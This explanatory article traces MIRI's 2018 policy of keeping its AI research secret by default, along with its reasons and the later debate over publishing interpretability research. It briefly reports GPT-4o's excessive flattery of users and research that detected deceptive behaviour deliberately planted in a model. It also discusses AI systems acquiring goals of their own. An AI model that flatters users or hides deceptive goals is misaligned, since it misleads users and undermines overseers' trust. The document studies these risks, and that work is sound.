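# MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping its AI research secret by default

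## MIRI and the research it decided to withhold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how to avert them. In November 2018 it announced that from then on it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. This was an odd step for a research charity, because people expect research charities to do good by publishing, and MIRI had been publishing mathematics for years.

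MIRI had changed course before. Until 2012 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold the conference, took its present name and, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, shifted from outreach to mathematical research. Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015, according to his Effective Altruism Forum post *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, was a senior researcher. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), a survey for donors, describes MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It was still small, spending just over $3.75 million in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

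### What MIRI feared from AGI

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive effect on the world. Researchers in this field use "capabilities" for what AI systems can do and "alignment" for the problem of making them pursue the goals their makers intend. MIRI feared that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across most intellectual work, before anyone knew how to align it. Nate Soares (2018) announced the secrecy policy in *2018 Update*, where he called AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers reached it by brute force and with techniques that are hard to interpret.

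He mainly had in mind gradient descent, the technique that underlies nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent starts with a model full of more or less arbitrary numbers, measures how wrong its outputs are on example data, and calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error. It makes all the changes together and repeats this, often millions of times, until the error is low.

Nobody chooses the final numbers or can read off from them what the finished system is aiming at. Soares explained the danger by comparing it to evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, yet it produced brains that want things that used to help with that, such as sweet food and sex, so people now eat ice cream and use contraception. A powerful AI might likewise come out of training with internal goals that matched its makers' target only during training. This argument rests on one analogy,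 and Soares did not claim otherwise. He admitted that he could not yet talk sense about large parts of the question.

MIRI also thought AGI might arrive soon. After successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, its senior staff considered AGI before 2035 more likely than they had a year or two before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) records that they still gave medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by then.

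A model's weights are easier to keep secret than the ideas behind it. The weights are the numbers that gradient descent produces, and a company can lock up the file that holds them. Even an employee who knows everything about how the model works cannot recite billions of numbers to a competitor. Gradient descent itself is an idea, so anyone who understands it can explain it, use it at a new employer or write it out from memory. "Insight" here means an idea of that kind, about how to build or understand AI, that a person can remember. MIRI proposed to withhold mostly insights. It had no valuable weights to guard, and Soares wrote that it was not particularly focused on neural networks.

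### Deconfusion

MIRI called the insights it was seeking "deconfusion", which Soares defined as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At ten, he could ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, but he had no coherent way to answer. He said the best mathematicians of 1700 didn't either. Deconfusion is hard to achieve but fairly easy to pass on. Soares was no Georg Cantor, but by twenty he could think clearly about infinity because he could learn what later mathematicians had worked out.

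The post's main example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday, invented a formal language for these ideas, and expressed them in what Soares counts as three lines (textbooks usually print four equations). Physicists could then share the understanding accurately and build on it quickly. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notes. He wrote that most of it was a form of rambling and that practical scientists lost little by waiting for the short version.

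The comparison to Faraday and Maxwell fits poorly with secrecy. Maxwell, who was not a member of Faraday's laboratory, could distil Faraday's intuitions because Faraday had published them. A group that keeps its research secret has to rely on its own members to do that work.

Soares also gave an example from the field of AI risk. He recalled that in 1998 even people who are now serious thinkers about AI risk got lost in objections such as the idea that one could always unplug a dangerous machine. By 2018, he said, a fourteen-year-old could skip that stage by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. MIRI claimed some of the credit for this progress. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, as saying that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

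### Agent foundations and logical induction

Before 2017, MIRI pursued deconfusion mainly through mathematics. Its 2014 research agenda, called agent foundations, concerned idealised reasoners and decision-makers. Textbook models place the agent outside the world it acts on, like a player looking down at a chessboard. MIRI wanted a theory that fitted real agents, which are part of the world and smaller than it, have to reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other.

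The programme's best-known result is logical induction, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented as a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Mathematicians often judge how likely such statements are to be true. In 2016, for example, they had a good deal of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but no proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it was proved ten years later with the help of AI.

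Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about the result of a calculation. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true by calculation alone, so every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it probability zero. The theory thus rules out the probability of about 10 per cent that a sensible person would give before doing the calculation.

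Garrabrant and colleagues replaced that law with a weaker requirement, described in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical statement becomes a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner meets the requirement, called the logical induction criterion, if no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

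The criterion rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. If the reasoner charges 60 cents each for the claims that a certain program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1, a trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.20 and will owe at most $1, since at most one claim can be true. If the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for digit after digit, a trader can buy every share, collect $1 on roughly one in ten, and profit without limit. Prices that no such trader can exploit must, in the long run, respect logical relationships and settle near 10 cents for unpredictable digits. If a mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be right, the prices of the mathematician's other conjectures must also rise well before they are proved.

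The paper contains an algorithm that provably meets the criterion. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that Scott Garrabrant found it while trying to make one algorithm spot both logical relationships and statistical regularities, which MIRI had so far managed only with separate algorithms. The algorithm had no practical use, because it wastes computing resources and behaves well only in the limit or after a wait too long to be useful. Garrabrant and his co-authors called their account impractical.

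MIRI was interested in logical induction because a theory of reasoning with limited computing power should make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way, according to a document published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds MIRI. Soares valued the result because a few years earlier nobody could write down, even in principle, how to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers had no use for it. Even so, according to Salamon, MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, so its caution predated the 2018 policy.

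### The new research directions

The policy mainly hid a second line of work that MIRI added in 2017 and called its new research directions. A predecessor of this work began around 2015 with Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher. By 2018 the new directions were based on separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. They had the same aim as agent foundations, deconfusion, but pursued it by building software on which the researchers could test their intuitions. Soares listed three high-level themes but declined to give technical details.

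Of the three, the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" has the widest scope. Optimisation here means finding whatever scores best by some measure, as gradient descent does when it adjusts weights. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and align from the outset. Soares said that it need not beat existing machine learning on efficiency or ease of use, but he wanted it to be broadly applicable in the way that gradient descent is, which is a very large ambition for a team of this size. MIRI had argued in its fundraising post the year before that developers of AGI must be able to say what problem each part of their system is working on and why the parts are safe together, much as a security engineer can for well-built software. It expected that, with most approaches to AGI, developers could not work this out afterwards without years of delay.

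Another theme was to find parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". Soares did not want this to mean "good old-fashioned AI", the older style of program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. He also did not want work with no connection at all to subsymbolic processing, the kind that goes on in a neural network, where a single number usually stands for nothing a person could name. He gave no example of work that avoids both.

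The last theme was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into a computational environment. Soares did not name the problems. The closest example is a question in the recruiting part of the same post, about whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper bound on the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser. A developer with such a method could perhaps check that a system was not running a powerful search of its own that nobody had asked for.

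MIRI also disclosed that it wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program's parts fit together before it runs. The researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind these checks, in which a program can also be a proof. Soares promoted this to applicants as a source of clear feedback, since code either passes the type checker or does not.

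Working on software also widened the range of people MIRI could employ. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but that good engineers could now help too. MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff, mostly engineers, in the two years from the end of 2017. The first included a former Google engineer with a doctorate in mathematics and the former lead architect of a search startup. MIRI (2018) announced two more in September, Buck Shlegeris from PayPal and Ben Weinstein-Raun from the self-driving car company Cruise, and MIRI's *December 2018 newsletter* (2018) announced James Payor and the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett. Applicants needed roughly the ability of a top Google programmer, but not a doctorate or a background in machine learning. For the projects that most excited MIRI, they also had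 to work in Berkeley, California.

Joining MIRI did not always mean working on the secret projects. Kmett later wrote on the forum LessWrong that he mostly worked alongside them, on software libraries and on obstacles in neighbouring research, because some of what he wanted to do needed a lot of outside feedback and would not have worked in secret.

Outsiders could not judge the quality of the withheld research, and the public description offers little to go on. Soares called it "blue sky" research that most outsiders would regard as of academic interest only, and said its algorithms would not be used for tasks such as sorting cat pictures any time soon. By his own account, the evidence that it was reducing confusion consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He did report one concrete by-product, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents"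 problem, which concerns how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that it builds. He said a paper would eventually follow, and MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in May 2019.

MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations work, but its publications no longer represented its research as a whole. Garrabrant, who led that programme, found that more of MIRI's 2018 research was non-public than he had expected when making his forecasts for the year. By the end of 2020 the new directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) adds that most of its other research was non-public as well.

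Later descriptions by insiders are consistent with the 2018 themes and add little to them. In November 2019, Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his technical job consisted of thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things related to it. Soares gave slightly more detail in December 2020. He wrote that the non-public research that had excited him most was an attempt to develop practically feasible foundations for alignable AI that did not go through gradient descent, and reported that the project had largely failed.

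## What the policy said and how release was decided

Outsiders never saw the failed project because of a rule that Soares announced on 22 November 2018. From then on, he wrote, most results found inside MIRI would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside", meaning MIRI could say in advance how publishing the result would make AI safer. He called research under this rule "nondisclosed-by-default".

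Most scientists publish unless they have a reason not to. Under MIRI's policy, even a harmless result would normally stay internal unless it promised a particular benefit to someone outside. Donald Hobson proposed a milder rule in a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement. Hobson wanted MIRI to put material online once it was confident that the material was safe, even as rough scraps, because future recruits would read those too.

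MIRI described the policy's scope differently at different times. *MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser* (2018), published four days later, presented nondisclosure as the policy for the new research directions. That month's MIRI newsletter described it as a default for "new results" of any kind, and in May 2019 MIRI applied it to its research overall. The broader version is closer to what MIRI did.

### Five reasons and five costs

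Soares gave a short list of reasons, which in plain words were these:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Its half-formed ideas would be of little use to a wider audience.
- Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write everything up or defend their intuitions in public.
- An insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about that.
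- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before telling the world than before telling a colleague.

Most of this argument is about speed. The danger of helping capabilities research comes up only in the last two points, and even there Soares was partly complaining that fear slows people down. Someone who thought MIRI's insights harmless could therefore accept much of the case if they believed that secrecy helps people think. Soares supported that belief with reports from MIRI's own researchers, including himself. They said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave. These are the impressions of people who already favoured working this way, and Soares gave no comparison of what they produced with and without secrecy.

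He also thought that privacy helped concentration, though he did not count this as a major consideration. He wrote that early scientific work had often come from solitary or isolated people, and that many startup founders liked to work in "stealth mode", before the public knows what they are making. He said he wanted the whole list to convey what he believed, and was not trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same.

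Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and harder to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to work with people before hiring them. Alignment researchers elsewhere would miss insights they could have built on. MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and distant colleagues. Donors would have less information for deciding whether MIRI deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction.

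He was not very worried about the loss to outsiders, because he doubted they were getting much from MIRI's work. He had repeatedly met people who had read its papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He meant to work hard on recruitment and expected to accept the other drawbacks in full. To help recruitment, MIRI brought candidates in. In 2018 it ran eight workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, each lasting four and a half days with all expenses paid, and it hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each. One of that year's workshop participants joined MIRI full-time and four became interns. By the end of 2019, according to *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), its hires typically came through these workshops.

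The costs were also why MIRI had not applied the rule to most of its research years earlier. It had once thought it was especially well placed to do outreach. Soares contrasted 2018 with the "pre-Puerto-Rico days", before a January 2015 conference where prominent AI researchers discussed long-term safety with groups such as MIRI. By 2018 he thought that most of the world's research motivated by AGI safety was really an attempt to influence or enlarge the field, and that MIRI would do more good by working directly on the technical problem. Money was also less of a constraint. Four days after the announcement, MIRI reported that it had raised about $4.3 million since January and had enough reserves for about a year and a half.

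### From discovery to release

Soares's recruiting pitch included the problem of putting an upper bound on the optimisation inside a program. If a MIRI researcher solved it, developers could use the solution to check AI systems, but others might use the same understanding to build more powerful ones.

A researcher who expects to publish faces this worry early. It is hard to settle because, as Soares put it, one cannot easily know what ideas may follow five or ten years after an insight. The easiest response is to drop the line of thought. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues flinched away from ideas in this way, often without quite noticing, and that the area they avoided might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for.

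Under the 2018 rule, a researcher could tell colleagues about a new idea straight away, at least in principle, though MIRI at one point also banned asking colleagues about their projects. Colleagues could then test the idea, extend it or find the mistake in it. MIRI thus moved the risk check from before internal sharing to the point when someone proposed outside release. By then the group would know more about where the idea led, so its judgement should be better. Until then, however, more people would know an idea whose dangers nobody had assessed, and safety would depend on their keeping it secret.

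When deciding whether to release a finding, MIRI could tell everyone, nobody, only other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to the common good and a "security mindset", roughly the habit of assuming that a system will fail in ways its builders have not thought of. Soares wanted MIRI to consider differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, both in these decisions and in choosing which findings to develop further. On that principle, MIRI would have a good reason to release the bound on optimisation if it helped people check AI systems much more than it helped them build stronger ones.

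Soares presented the policy as a delay. He wrote that MIRI would eventually have to release its findings for them to affect how people build AI. He wanted to wait until the ideas were as easy to pass on as Maxwell's equations, though he did not expect them to become quite so compact. He would share them sooner with a project that had the right commitments and asked for them. He admitted that the wait might be very long, and that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to spend effort finding it themselves.

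A result could also be delayed without anyone thinking it dangerous. This seems to have happened with Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling agents problem. MIRI ranked it above its recent public work in agent foundations, which it called relatively small by comparison. Soares explained in a footnote that he was not putting much time into writing papers, and writing was less urgent under the new priorities. Neither remark suggests that the result was considered dangerous.

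The announcement contains no procedure for release. Soares did not say who would make the "explicit decision", how a researcher should ask for one, or how much risk of advancing AI capabilities would be too much. He set no date for reconsidering withheld results and named no outside reviewer. He came closest to describing a process in a footnote about the closed retreats, where he wrote that ideas would leave them, if at all, only after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support".

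MIRI's own people judged whether to release a result. An outside reviewer would have had to learn the insight and could not then unlearn it, but Soares was already prepared to share some findings with groups he trusted, and MIRI could have asked a member of one of them to review results. Because MIRI set no dates, outsiders could not tell whether a result was still maturing or MIRI had abandoned it.

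### Evan Hubinger's exception

MIRI hired Evan Hubinger, who did not want to work under the rule, and agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. Hubinger had interned at MIRI and then at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) announced that his research there would stay public by default. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of making the goals an AI system acquires in training match the target its makers trained it on. He believed the work needed collaboration with both the safety and machine learning communities, and he planned to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere.

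Hubinger promised to review each result for possible harm before disclosing it and to try to publish anything that he did not think posed a meaningful risk. His rule and MIRI's would therefore treat a plainly dangerous result alike, and probably a plainly useful and safe one too. They differ on the many results that seem harmless but are of uncertain usefulness, which Hubinger would publish and MIRI would keep secret by default. His agenda was perhaps easy to exempt because it concerned amplification, a method that Paul Christiano of OpenAI had already proposed in public.

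A reply under Hubinger's post offered a relaxed reading of the policy. Soares probably wrote it, since MIRI reported soon afterwards that he had recently expressed similar thoughts about nondisclosure. According to the reply, if everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. The policy was "there to enable researchers, not to annoy them". Nondisclosure would help most when part of a researcher felt uneasy about publishing, because it let them put off the decision.

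This partly answers who decides. The researchers on the programme can release work if they all agree, but if any of them has doubts, the default of secrecy applies. This is very different from the lengthy and irritating process in the 2018 footnote. It also relies on researchers to judge the risk of their own work. The reply's author recognised that, because machine learning rewards publication, many people would conclude without enough evidence that their work was obviously safe. MIRI wanted to be a place where deciding against publishing was socially comfortable. The reply did not discuss the opposite mistake, in which a researcher withholds work because it is unfinished or unimpressive and the default makes that easy.

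### What MIRI went on publishing

MIRI finished publishing one of its best-known works in the month it announced the policy. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, recasts the agent foundations agenda as several approaches to one unsolved problem, how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its environment.

Garrabrant had forecast how much progress MIRI would make on each part of this agenda in 2018, on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. In May 2019 MIRI published his forecasts beside his scores for the work it had made public.

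| Area | Forecast | Score | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 | A prisoner's dilemma in which the players must pay to model each other |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can represent a world larger than itself) | 3 | 1 | A Bayesian form of logical induction, not yet written up |
| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust its successors and helpers) | 2 | 1 | A solution to one version of the tiling problem, for reasoners that use logical induction |
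| Subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of an agent from working against it) | 2 | 2 | A paper on AI systems that acquire goals of their own, then forthcoming |
| Other | 2 | 2 | *Embedded Agency* |

Three of the five scores fell short of the forecast. MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress, and a low score could mean either slow research or more secrecy than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not easily predict what it would disclose.

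*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper on systems with goals of their own, came out in 2019. Hubinger wrote it with Garrabrant and three researchers from outside MIRI. It covers the danger that Soares had illustrated with evolution and ice cream, so MIRI was willing to discuss in detail the problem it feared most. MIRI was extremely happy with the conversations and research that followed elsewhere. That year *The Journal of Philosophy* also accepted a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein.

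MIRI singled out two theoretical frameworks from its public work of 2020. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. A frame is in effect a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. Researchers can draw different tables for the same situation, for instance by counting a robot's arm as part of the robot or as part of its surroundings, and study how the tables are related.

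Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian learner does well if one of its hypotheses is true, but a reasoner smaller than the world cannot list every way the world might be. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify a set of probability distributions, leaving open what the reasoner cannot model, and the reasoner chooses the action with the best worst case.

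All this was substantial work, but MIRI described it as "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". It released little about the software projects beyond general progress reports. In MIRI's December 2019 report, Soares illustrated the kind of progress he meant with the realisation that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, was the right tool for three seemingly different problems. He did not say what the problems were.

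## Why an alignment insight might speed up dangerous AI

Nobody could build a dangerous machine just by learning that order theory fits three unnamed problems, but MIRI worried about what such findings might lead to after many clever people had worked on them for years. Although this was only one of the reasons Soares listed, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) attributed the policy to MIRI's fear that open publishing could help bring about an unchecked superintelligent machine.

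### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained the worry with two analogies. One was interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the errors can build up unnoticed over a long calculation. An ordinary program gives the square root of 2 as 1.414214, without showing how far off that might be. With interval arithmetic, the program takes a lower and an upper bound for the input, say 1.99 and 2.01, and returns bounds that must contain the true root, about 1.410 and 1.418. The method takes careful thought to design and adds work for the computer, so nobody would use it to make a program faster.

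Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights made AI systems safer without making them more powerful, MIRI should spread its research as widely as possible, because it would want the people building powerful AI to adopt it.

Soares's other analogy was probability theory, which Pascal and Fermat began in 1654 with questions about gambling. It cannot by itself tell a cat from a dog, and Soares noted that a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and it still defines the error that gradient descent usually reduces when it trains a classifier. The network gives each possible label a probability, and its error on a picture is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. If it gives "cat" 20 per cent for a picture of a cat, the error is 1.61; at 90 per cent, the error is 0.11.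 Training therefore adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, a method statisticians were using before there were electronic computers.

An alignment insight might also speed up dangerous AI. MIRI wanted a theory of optimisation good enough to let people aim a powerful system at a chosen task, but someone who understood optimisation that well might also see how to build a stronger optimiser. Soares wrote that in this case it was "much less clear" that sharing the insight widely would do good.

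Soares favored delay because he thought MIRI could not sort its insights into these two kinds and publish only one of them. In his view, it was too hard to foresee which other ideas an insight would lead to.

MIRI had already tried to sort safe results from dangerous ones. Salamon described a "paranoid" effort to make sure that logical induction was safe to release, and called timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when others can predict one's choice, an even more extreme example. She did not describe how MIRI had checked either of them. If Soares was right about prediction, such a check could catch an obvious danger but could not guarantee that a result would remain safe.

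### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the worry could affect a decision about whether to publish. Suppose MIRI has an insight with a 10 per cent chance of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, publishing it brings dangerous AI forward by 12 months, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 months. Publishing also speeds up alignment work by an average of 1 month. If a month of alignment progress is worth as much as a month of extra time before dangerous AI arrives, publishing causes a net loss of 0.2 months, and MIRI should withhold the insight.

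The margin is thin, and changing only the chance of hazard reverses the answer:

| Chance that the insight is hazardous | Expected loss from publishing | Gain for alignment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 1 month | Publish |
| 8.3% | 1 month | 1 month | Either |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1 month | Withhold |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1 month | Withhold |

The break-even risk is one in twelve, so MIRI could apply the rule only if it could tell a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. It would have to do this for ideas whose consequences Soares said nobody could foresee. If outsiders would have reached the same insight nine months later anyway, publishing could bring dangerous AI forward by only nine months, and the expected loss at a 10 per cent risk would fall to 0.9 months.

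The calculation is a simple case of differential technological development because it weighs how much publishing helps capabilities against how much it helps alignment. A rule against ever helping capabilities research would forbid publishing in every row of the table.

### Work that may never apply

All this assumes that MIRI's research could matter to people who build AI. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, doubted that. In 2017 he put the chance that agent foundations would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25 per cent. He could find no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also suspected that such theories would demand too much computation and that their concepts would not match how real systems work. He put the chance that even a mature version of the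 programme would significantly help people build aligned AI lower, at about 10 per cent, because he expected other methods to solve much of the alignment problem.

A theory that never applies to anything seems unlikely to be a serious hazard. Dewey's 25 per cent chance that the work will apply is still compatible with the 10 per cent in the example, if two in five applicable insights are hazardous. But doubts about whether the work will apply reduce the good it can do as well as the harm. If the chance of applying halves, the expected loss from publishing falls to 0.6 months and the gain for alignment to half a month, so withholding is still slightly better. The drawbacks of secrecy, such as losing recruits and outside criticism, do not halve, so the less likely MIRI's insights were to matter, the weaker its case for hiding them.

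A theory can also influence a field without applying to it directly. Dewey's example of an inapplicable theory was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Yet two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration for their work. Two remarks in private conversation are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of influence that MIRI feared.

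In a 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares defended agent foundations by pointing out that Bayesian probability helps justify methods in modern machine learning. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways. A year later he used probability theory as his example of an insight that might be unsafe to share. So the more MIRI's research succeeded by his standards, the more reason he had to worry about publishing it.

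Dewey was judging agent foundations, though, and MIRI mainly withheld its software projects. Those projects were more dangerous in theory, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. But MIRI did not require the alternative to be as fast or as easy to use as gradient descent, so it would have had limited appeal to companies, and the search largely failed.

### If AGI comes soon

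The danger would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, Soares wrote in the 2018 post, because MIRI's results would then have little chance to influence capabilities research. Most of their value would lie in whatever they could do directly for systems based on deep learning. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if it came soon.

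By December 2026 that condition had largely been met. The strongest AI systems were neural networks, which companies had made capable largely by applying gradient descent with far more data and computing power than anyone used in 2018. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of models, reports that methods for understanding these systems have lagged behind their capabilities. This is the opaque, brute-force route that Soares feared, and AI companies took it without any theory like the one MIRI was seeking.

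That makes it less likely that releasing MIRI's withheld insights would have caused harm, though it does not prove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened. It also makes long delays more harmful, since an insight that comes out after others have built AGI is too late to help align it. Soares was in effect guarding against slower progress, in which capabilities researchers would have had decades to exploit MIRI's ideas. That was reasonable in 2018, but progress turned out to be faster, and in that case the policy did the least good and carried the most risk.

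### Closing interpretability research

Progress through deep learning makes another kind of alignment research, interpretability, look more hazardous. Interpretability researchers study how trained models work inside, so their findings concern the same neural networks that companies are trying to improve. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that such research should not necessarily stay open for ever, and encouraged researchers to keep their work closed once they gained understanding that could significantly advance capabilities.

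He thought interpretability was some of the best research that many people could do in small steps, and guessed that it was not yet close to dangerous insights. Making it secret immediately would also stop it from growing. But he expected that if the field succeeded enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capabilities improvements first. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered secrecy about outright capabilities research much more important, and said that researchers would have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves.

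Under the 2023 proposal, interpretability researchers would publish until they saw danger coming, which reverses MIRI's 2018 default of withholding results until it saw a benefit in release. The newer rule therefore needs the foresight that Soares had said nobody possessed. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) gathered opinions from people in the field, and the problem came up both there and in the discussion underneath. One commenter doubted that insights divide into those for building strong AI and those for aiming it, comparing them to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Even where an insight does favour one side, the commenter expected people to find out only years after publication.

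Hobbhahn and Chan recommended a policy between the two defaults, which they called differential publishing. Work that could greatly advance capabilities would go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and everything else would be public. They warned that a few decisions would account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. An average such as the 10 per cent in the example can hide this, because most insights may have almost no effect on capabilities while a rare one has an enormous effect.

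### What interpretability has done for capabilities

By then researchers had a real case to argue about, a language model design called H3, introduced in a December 2022 paper. Its authors said they were inspired by a study of "induction heads" by the AI company Anthropic. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. H3 replaces attention, the mechanism by which a model compares every word of a text with every other. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about H3, explains that the computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, n², while H3's grows only with n log n. Leaving constant factors aside, a text of 100,000 words takes 10 billion steps with attention and about 1.7 million with H3. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and also drew on the induction heads study.

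Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no gain of this sort had reached the strongest models or lasted as models grew. But he argued that this did not justify publishing everything, because so few advances last that each case is weak evidence about the risk, and one that did last could be very large.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the field more credit. He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining a network's outputs to find a record-setting image classifier. He also credits careful study of models with improving positional encodings, the numbers that tell a model where each word stands in a text, and writes that today's models could not handle such long texts without these improvements. His examples answer the objection that scaling always beats human insight, but he uses "interpretability" broadly enough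 to include almost any close analysis of a network. Potts is much less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety, and has no example of it solving a problem like the excessive flattery of users by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. People noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing later stages of training and the model's standing instructions.

These cases suggest that capabilities benefit first, which gives Soares's argument some support. That support is limited because the gains were modest and because Barez and colleagues describe at least one relevant safety result, in which researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deceptive behaviour that had been deliberately planted in it.

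By 2026, researchers were making more use of interpretability to improve training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes work that identified the neurons most sensitive to particular languages and achieved significant gains by updating less than 1 per cent of the model. Goodfire's *Intentional design* says the company wants to guide training by understanding what a model is learning, with fewer invented facts as an early goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports initial success in using a model's internal signals to improve reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs, but says that turning such insights systematically into better algorithms remains the main challenge.

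Insights about controlling AI can help capabilities even more directly, because a model that does what its users want is a better product. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought they were asking about the wrong technique and pointed instead to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2023 this alignment method was, in his words, "currently changing the world", and researchers were only then rushing to ask whether it had done more good than harm.

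### Replies to Soares

Casper also observed that many interpretability techniques make models easier to understand but worse at their tasks. He thought it might be especially important to publish these techniques, which resemble interval arithmetic. He suggested that researchers often should not do work they consider too risky to publish, and Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, agreed that most such work was probably not worth doing. This advice is close to the opposite of MIRI's policy, under which researchers were to pursue an idea first and worry about publication later. It works only if researchers can tell early which projects will prove risky, and it makes them worry about publication from the start, which MIRI wanted to spare its researchers.

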